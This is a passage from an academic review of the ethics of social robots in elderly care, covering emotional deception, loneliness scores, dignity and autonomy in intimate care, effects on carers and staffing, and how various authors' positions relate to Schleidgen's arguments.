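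Anouk van Maris and colleagues tested emotional deception more directly in *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020). Older people in two retirement villages had eight sessions with a teaching robot over four weeks. The robot behaved emotionally in some sessions and not in others. Its emotional behaviour made no apparent difference to how well people accepted it, how they perceived the interaction or how attached they became. Attachment ranged from low to medium and did not appear to grow over time, so van Maris and colleagues thought participants might not be distressed by losing the robot.

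They warned against drawing firm conclusions from questionnaires. People can also accept an emotional robot and an unemotional one equally well while holding different beliefs about what the first one feels. Four weeks of lessons are a poor guide to what happens when a lonely person lives with a robot pet for years. The study gives some reason to doubt that displayed emotion quickly produces strong attachment, but it does not rule out that some people were deceived.

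### Why a lower loneliness score is not enough

Researchers often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about how often people feel, for example, that they lack companionship. A fall in the score is good evidence that someone feels less lonely. A critic of deception can accept this and still object, because the deception may be what made the person feel better. Suppose a nursing home sent a resident cheerful letters in the name of a dead friend. Her score might well improve, but most people would still think the home had wronged her.

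The score also does not show what caused the improvement. Randall and colleagues point out that some robots help people stay in touch with others. ElliQ, a talking device with a moving head and a tablet, entertains users and connects them with family and friends. A woman who feels less lonely because she now speaks to her son every day is not under an illusion, but she may have the same score as a woman who believes that the device enjoys her company.

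Randall and colleagues criticise research on robots for neglecting the parts of a good life other than feeling well. They distinguish happiness, which robot studies often measure with scales such as the UCLA loneliness scale, from a sense of meaning in life. They interviewed 17 older people and collected 100 survey responses, some from the same people. Participants often found meaning in helping others, in their families and in everyday activities. Looking after Paro may feel like helping someone, but it helps nobody, and a loneliness questionnaire would not show the difference. Most of the participants who saw QT liked it, but those who lived alone were less willing to have it at home. This suggests that the people with the least company may not be the ones who welcome a robot most, although participants had seen QT only in a four-minute video or a demonstration of about five minutes.

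Loneliness scores still matter. For a woman with severe dementia who is frightened every evening, relief may matter more than an accurate belief about a robot seal, especially if she can no longer retain that belief. Sparrow himself considers the duty to see the world accurately weak, and it is hard to see how it could bind someone who cannot fulfil it. For residents who can still understand what a robot is, a trial could test whether the benefit depends on the illusion. Staff would remind one group at every session that the seal is a machine and feels nothing, and would give the other group no such reminder. If loneliness fell equally in both groups, a home could tell residents the truth without losing the benefit.

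## Dignity, autonomy and the replacement of human carers

The literature raises many concerns besides deception and loneliness. For *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) searched four databases in early 2023, screened 1,518 publications and included 248. They sorted the arguments into hazards, opportunities and unsettled questions, with 60 broad headings covering effects on care recipients, caregivers or society as a whole.

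Many of the concerns are paired with a possible benefit. A robot may make a resident less dependent on other people but more dependent on a machine that can break down. It may relieve an exhausted carer who would otherwise neglect her, or it may do a job badly because it wasn't designed for it. The journal version, *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (2026), adds that a robot that communicates by sound may exclude people who cannot hear or speak well. Leineweber and colleagues do not weigh these points against each other or assess the quality of the publications, because they know of no accepted method for either. The review therefore shows how wide the debate is, but not which side has the better arguments. They also warn that many claims about benefits and harms still lack evidence.

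Part of the disagreement is about what care is. Leineweber and colleagues use the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's distinction between goal-oriented care, which aims at results such as getting a glass of water to the patient, and practice-oriented care, which is close to Coghlan's humanistic care. Most authors think no current robot can provide practice-oriented care.

### The case against replacing human contact

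Amanda and Noel Sharkey made an influential case for caution in a 2012 paper. *Potentials and challenges of social robots in relationships with older people* lists the six topics of the Sharkeys' paper: loss of human contact, objectification (treating a person as a thing), privacy, liberty, deception together with infantilisation, and human control over robots.

The Sharkeys' argument about contact is strongest for the tasks that engineers most want to automate. Cleaning, lifting and carrying people are often called "dull and dirty" work. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat, the Sharkeys reply that these tasks in particular require and promote trust between carer and patient. A resident who has few visitors may have her longest conversation of the day while someone washes her, and she loses that conversation if a robot takes over.

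A robot can objectify patients and restrict their liberty even if it works perfectly. A machine that lifts a frightened woman without detecting her fear treats her much like an object. The Sharkeys also foresee robots with paternalistic programming, for example one that does nothing else until the patient has taken her medicine. Nurses can be overbearing too, but a patient can argue with a nurse, who may accept her argument.

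The Sharkeys object to using robots in place of people, which they expect to happen even though robots cannot replace human love and attention. But they do not reject care robots altogether. As van Maris and colleagues point out in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, the Sharkeys themselves raise counterarguments, such as that a robot can also reduce isolation and give people more opportunities for conversation.

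### Robots that support human care

The Deutscher Ethikrat is more willing to use robots but sets conditions. It holds that good care must preserve a person's abilities and always involves a relationship between people, so robots may complement human care but not replace it. It avoids the term "nursing robot", which might suggest that a machine could be a nurse's equal.

Carer and resident should decide together whether to use a robot, but the resident has the final say. If she cannot give informed consent, relatives, nurses and doctors should work out what she would presumably want. The council does not accept savings alone as a justification for using robots, and it does not want spending on them to reduce the money for other care. It also recommends that guidelines name the activities in which homes should not use robots, and that there be evidence that a robot improves care before it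 becomes standard.

Aimee van Wynsberghe starts with the design of the robot. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, explain that she combines value-sensitive design, a method of considering values while a technology is being developed, with the care ethics of the political theorist Joan Tronto. Tronto divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and paying attention to how the other person responds. These phases call for attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

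A designer can ask how a robot would affect each of these qualities. Suppose a hospital wants to make lifting patients easier. A fully automatic lift might be competent, but nobody might be beside the bed to see the patient wince. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that the nurse wears, would take the strain off the nurse's back and keep nurse and patient face to face. Both would move the patient equally well, but the exoskeleton would be better on Tronto's account.

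Pirni and colleagues doubt that attention to particular relationships is enough to guide designers in programming a robot, so they add two general principles, autonomy and vulnerability. Tronto considers such principles too broad to justify what a carer does in a particular case.

It can be hard to tell whether a robot complements a person or replaces her. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, imagine a woman called Anna who visits her grandmother every week and then buys her a Pepper robot. If Anna stops visiting, the robot has replaced her. But she may also visit less often while both of them enjoy the visits more, because the robot keeps her grandmother alert and gives them something to talk about. Similarly, a nursing home that buys a robot instead of filling a vacant post dismisses nobody, but its residents see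 fewer people. The Ethikrat's condition on spending is meant for such cases, but the council does not say how much human care a home must provide.

### When a robot may be better than a person

Felber and colleagues go further and argue that for some tasks a robot may be preferable to a person. They focus on "social dignity", which can rise or fall with our experiences of other people, rather than on the dignity that every human being has regardless of how others treat her. Social dignity consists of self-respect and the respect others show us.

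Adults in our society normally use the toilet, wash and dress alone, and this privacy helps them keep their self-respect. A human helper takes away this privacy. Felber and colleagues regard a robot as a tool, so a person who uses one still has privacy. The person also loses little company, because these tasks are not social occasions. Felber and colleagues do not extend the argument to meals, hairdressing or medical examinations, which they would mostly leave to people.

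Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, support a similar view with interviews of 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professionals in German-speaking Switzerland. Many participants found Pepper cold and doubted that it could respond to feelings. But one older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than let so many different carers see her in that state.

Mihailov and Wangmo argue that people use the word "human" both to describe and to praise. Human beings are capable of empathy, but they also judge others by their smell and appearance and lose patience with them. A carer's being human therefore does not show that her presence is good for the patient. A robot does not judge anyone or become irritated when a man with dementia asks the same question for the tenth time. Mihailov and Wangmo also distinguish reduced contact from emotional neglect. Children in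 Romanian orphanages suffered terribly because nobody held them or talked to them. This shows that people need a certain amount of contact, but it does not show that every reduction harms them.

This is a good reply to the view that less human contact is always worse. It is less reassuring for a resident who already has very little contact, since a small reduction may leave her with too little. The interviews are also weak evidence of what people would choose. Mihailov and Wangmo do not generalise from them, and participants had to imagine being washed by a robot. In *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, which covers two language regions of Switzerland, almost all participants thought robots like Pepper lack humanness and have no place in care.

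### Help with using the toilet

A nursing-home resident with a clear mind and weak legs may need help to get to the toilet, undress, clean herself and return to bed. Some machines can do part of this. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* mentions Robear, which lifts patients from bed to wheelchair, and the Curaco Smart Bidet, an automatic toileting aid. Felber and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no robot could do the whole job, but we can imagine one that does.

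A patient's dignity can be a reason to use a care robot and also a reason to send a nurse. With the robot, nobody would have to see her undressed. But it would move her about like a load, whereas a tactful nurse shows that he still respects her by knocking, looking away at the right moment and talking about something else.

Her autonomy also supports both recommendations. With the robot, she could go to the toilet whenever she liked. Ipke Wachsmuth, who wrote *Robots Like Me*, had a 92-year-old aunt who told him that she had lost her dignity because she had to wait for someone to change her diapers. She was also complaining about a lack of control. But the robot may need sensors that record when the resident goes and how long she takes, and she may not be able to stop it halfway. If the home reduces its night staff because it has the robot, she can no longer choose a nurse.

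People's preferences vary by task and by person. In a representative German survey cited by the Deutscher Ethikrat, three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take their medication, but only half approved of one that helps them go to the toilet. In *A robotic shower system*, some potential users wanted to shower with the robot for privacy and independence, while others preferred a person, partly for the conversation.

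The home should therefore ask her, and keep a nurse available so that she can refuse the robot. That does not help a woman with severe dementia who cannot say what she wants. Felber and colleagues consider dignity a better guide than autonomy in her case, since she has as much dignity as anyone else. But she may find the robot a relief or feel that something is attacking her, and the staff cannot predict which from the concept of dignity. Felber and colleagues acknowledge that people with dementia might feel treated like objects.

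### How one norm leads to different advice

Schleidgen, Kremling and colleagues (2022) address this kind of problem in *How to derive ethically appropriate recommendations for action?*, a paper on method that describes three levels of moral reasoning. The top level is a general principle. The middle level consists of moral judgments, which state who owes what to whom under certain general conditions. The bottom level consists of recommendations for a particular situation, and these also depend on facts.

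Their example is nursing homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nurses' duties to protect residents from physical pain and to promote their mental health can both be derived from the principle that everyone's wellbeing is to be promoted. The first duty may require less contact, to prevent infection, while the second may require more.

A single judgment can also lead to several recommendations. To protect residents from physical pain, nurses might screen them for infection, use telehealth devices to meet them less often, or discuss care plans with them and their relatives. Each recommendation needs a bridge principle to connect the facts with a duty. One such principle favours whatever achieves the goal more efficiently, which supports telehealth if there is evidence that care does not get worse. Another requires whatever furthers the inherent purpose of a practice, which supports discussing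 care plans if nursing is essentially about relationships. Schleidgen and colleagues stress that these arguments are only illustrations and that they do not endorse them, so the telehealth example is not a plea for replacing nurses with technology.

The method also works for the toilet case, though they do not apply it to care robots. The principle could be that carers must respect a resident's dignity. One person may take this to mean that carers should spare her unwanted exposure, and another that nobody should handle her like a thing. People who agree on the first reading can still disagree about whether the home should buy a robot or send the same familiar nurse every time. On the efficiency principle, the home should choose whichever causes less shame, which a trial could establish. On the principle about the purpose of nursing, it should send the nurse even if the robot would embarrass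 the resident slightly less.

Evidence can settle only part of the dispute about robots. Felber and colleagues would have a much stronger case if residents turned out to feel less ashamed with a robot than with a nurse they know, but someone who believes that nursing is essentially a relationship could accept this result and still object.

The method does not determine which bridge principle is correct. Schleidgen and colleagues admit that such principles differ in strength, and that the one about the purpose of a practice presupposes an Aristotelian view that not everyone shares. They leave the final choice between several justified recommendations to a later step that takes risks and resources into account. But a care home that followed their method would at least have to state why it thinks it owes its residents less shame or more contact.

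### Effects on carers

Robots also change the work of carers. In *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, Voinea and Wangmo (2025) write that researchers who consider carers at all usually ask only whether robots lighten their burden. They argue that care can also be meaningful work, which feels worthwhile to the carer and contributes something of value to the world. They name four sources of meaning: using one's skills and judgment, developing virtues such as empathy, serving a useful purpose, and connecting the work with the rest of one's life. Designers should build robots that support these, since carers who find their work meaningful tend to provide better care.

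On this view, two robots that save the same amount of time can have very different effects. If a lifting aid leaves a nurse with the energy to calm a frightened patient, it helps her use her skills. If a robot talks to the patient while the nurse cleans its sensors and checks its log, she may lift less but also have less reason to do the job. Leineweber and colleagues found similar worries in the literature, including that carers might end up supervising their machines. They also point out that authors often contradict themselves by promising that social robots will give carers more time for conversation, which is the task these robots are supposed to take over.

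In a study cited by the Deutscher Ethikrat, nurses welcomed technology for physically demanding work and documentation but were rather critical of it in social and emotional care. Carers need more than meaningful work, however. Voinea and Wangmo note that they often receive low pay and little recognition, and a care home could use talk of meaningful work as an excuse for not paying them more.

Robots might also affect how many carers there are. *How to express social presence* cites a projection that Germany will be short of 280,000 to 690,000 nursing staff by 2049. With a shortage that large, the alternative to a robot may often be no help at all. One family carer told Mihailov and Wangmo that people might then be very glad of a robot.

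So far there is little sign that robots make carers redundant. For *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may be better managed or richer than others, which would distort a simple comparison, so the economists used regional differences in robot subsidies to estimate the effect of adoption. Adopting robots increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to retain staff. The monthly wages of regular nurses fell, which the economists consider consistent with a lighter workload.

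This is evidence against the prediction that homes will inevitably use robots to cut staff. But Japan has a severe shortage of carers, and a home that could easily hire people might behave differently. Having more staff also doesn't prove that residents get more attention, especially if the new staff work part-time and the regular nurses work less.

Robots also create work. Mihailov and Wangmo cite research by James Wright, according to which Japanese care homes needed more human labour when they introduced robots, because staff had to make sure that the robots worked. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* describes an example from Finland, where Välkky, a remotely operated robot, was taken to a neurology ward. People held doors open for it and moved rugs out of its way, and a designer sewed mitts for its hands so that it could wear protective clothing. It could not be used for several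 hours between training sessions because, as a roboticist put it, its neck got tired. Välkky was an experiment, and a finished product should need less attention, but a care home that counts only the hours a robot saves will overestimate the benefit.

### Which positions fit Schleidgen's arguments

In his papers on robots, Schleidgen does not take a position on whether they should replace human carers, and editing the 2023 special issue did not commit him to one. One can still ask which positions are compatible with the claim in those papers that robots do not understand people well enough to be their partners in joint interaction.

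The Sharkeys' warning is compatible with Schleidgen and Friedrich's claim. A resident loses something when a conversation partner that does not understand her replaces a nurse who did. But the claim does not show that the replacement is wrong. That would require a further moral principle, for instance that a care home owes its residents the company of someone who can understand them. Schleidgen and Friedrich do not state such a principle.

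This view is also compatible with the argument from social dignity, and even strengthens it. A robot can spare a resident shame because no one is present who understands what it means to be naked and helpless. This advantage may disappear if the robot looks human. Felber and colleagues cite research in which people felt more observed the more human-like a machine was, and they recommend robots without human features for intimate tasks. Schleidgen and Friedrich also worry about human-like design, but their concern is that it raises false expectations.

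Schleidgen and Friedrich would probably find it hard to agree with Mihailov and Wangmo, who want nursing staff to see robots as "valuable team members" and think that conversational machines can make people feel heard. Schleidgen and Friedrich could accept that a resident feels heard but would deny that the robot has understood her. A team member in the full sense would also have to be a partner in joint interaction.

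The Deutscher Ethikrat comes closest to the position in Schleidgen's papers on robots. It too insists on a categorical difference between people and machines and holds that only people can bear moral responsibility. But its conclusion that robots should only complement human care also depends on the premise that good care is essentially a relationship between people. Schleidgen could accept or reject this premise without contradicting his papers.
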